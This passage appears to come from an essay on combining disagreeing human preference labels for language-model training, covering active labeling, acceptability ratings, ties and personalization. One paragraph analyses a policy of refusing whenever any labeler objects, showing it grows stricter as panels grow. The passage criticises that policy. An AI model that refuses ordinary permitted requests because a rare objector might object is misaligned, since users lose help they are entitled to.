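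Any such plan needs a rule for when to stop collecting labels. *ActiveLab* (2023) estimates whether it would be more useful to add another label to an already labeled item or to label a new one. It assumes that each item has a correct label, which labelers sometimes get wrong, so it could keep collecting labels on a contested pair even when there is no consensus to find. Baumler and colleagues' approach avoids this by stopping once the model's uncertainty about a pair matches the disagreement expected among people.

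Targeting may not save labels if the method ignores disagreement. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that, on simulated control tasks, methods often learned faster with targeted selection than with random selection when artificial labels came from a single consistent source. With real labels from a crowd, no method did better with targeted selection than with random selection. The researchers suspect that the crowd's preferences were too divided for methods designed for one labeler.

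### Answers that more people accept

A forced choice between two responses doesn't show whether people would also accept the one they rejected. Chua and colleagues asked their Malaysian participants whether each of three responses was acceptable. On 79 percent of 107 prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one response, so picking a single winner would have discarded a response that raters found acceptable.

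This percentage mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses and can't show that the responses appealed to different cultural groups. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If those acceptances had been scattered at random, about 80 percent of prompts would have had more than one response with majority support.

Acceptability ratings could still change how a developer resolves the ten-labeler example. Suppose everyone in group A accepts both responses, while everyone in group B accepts only Y. Then seven people accept X and all ten accept Y. Choosing Y would slightly disappoint six people, but choosing X would give three people an answer they reject.

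Sometimes a better response removes the conflict. Chua and colleagues give the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined. A response that explains both dates makes a vote between them unnecessary.

A clarifying question can also help when a prompt has several meanings, but AI judges may discourage it. Zhang and colleagues found that, on unclear prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses covering several interpretations and 6.9 to those asking for clarification. Clarifying questions don't help when the user's meaning is clear but people disagree about what the model should do.

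Recording a tie is not fully neutral, because it preserves any tendency to favor one response that the model learned from its original training text. If X and Y have equal scores, the formula for the ideal language model leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so a model that initially wrote X four times as often as Y will continue to do so.

A written policy can replace the vote. Zhang and colleagues mention the policy of refusing whenever anyone thinks complying is unsafe. This gives the most cautious labeler a veto, and it becomes stricter as the developer asks more people. If 1 percent of people object to a response, a panel of ten will include an objector about 10 percent of the time, and a panel of 370 about 98 percent of the time. A policy with a threshold, such as refusing when a fifth of labelers object, avoids this, but somebody has to choose the threshold.

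### Personalization and its limits

The most direct way to avoid picking a single winner is to give different users different answers. In the ten-labeler example, any single response satisfies at most six people. Giving X to group A and Y to group B satisfies nine, and letting each person choose satisfies all ten. Padmakumar and colleagues see personalization, or models adapted to particular communities, as a promising alternative to combining everyone's preferences.

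Demographic traits are a poor basis for personalization because they predict individual answers badly. A setting that users control, or their own past choices, would work better. The developer still needs a default for people who haven't expressed a preference, so personalization only reduces the number of people affected by a shared rule.

Personalization suits the most common causes of disagreement, such as preferences for short answers, plain language or bullet points, because satisfying one user's preference doesn't affect other users. It suits facts less well, since facts such as who won an election don't depend on what a user wants to hear. Shirali and colleagues likewise say that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

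The user's preference also can't settle a question when other people bear the consequences. Someone who asks for help tracking a former partner's phone may be happy with a detailed answer, but the former partner would not be. The same goes for requests for instructions for making a weapon, a message meant to humiliate a colleague, or advice on hitting a dog. The developer needs a norm here that applies to every user, and the people it protects may be neither chatbot users nor labelers.

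Some requests fall in between, such as one for a crude joke about group B. The user may want it for private amusement, which affects few other people, or may post it where members of group B will see it. The model usually can't predict which will happen. A developer could let users choose how crude the humor is but apply the same rule for everyone to jokes that demean a group. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give group B's labels in setting that rule.
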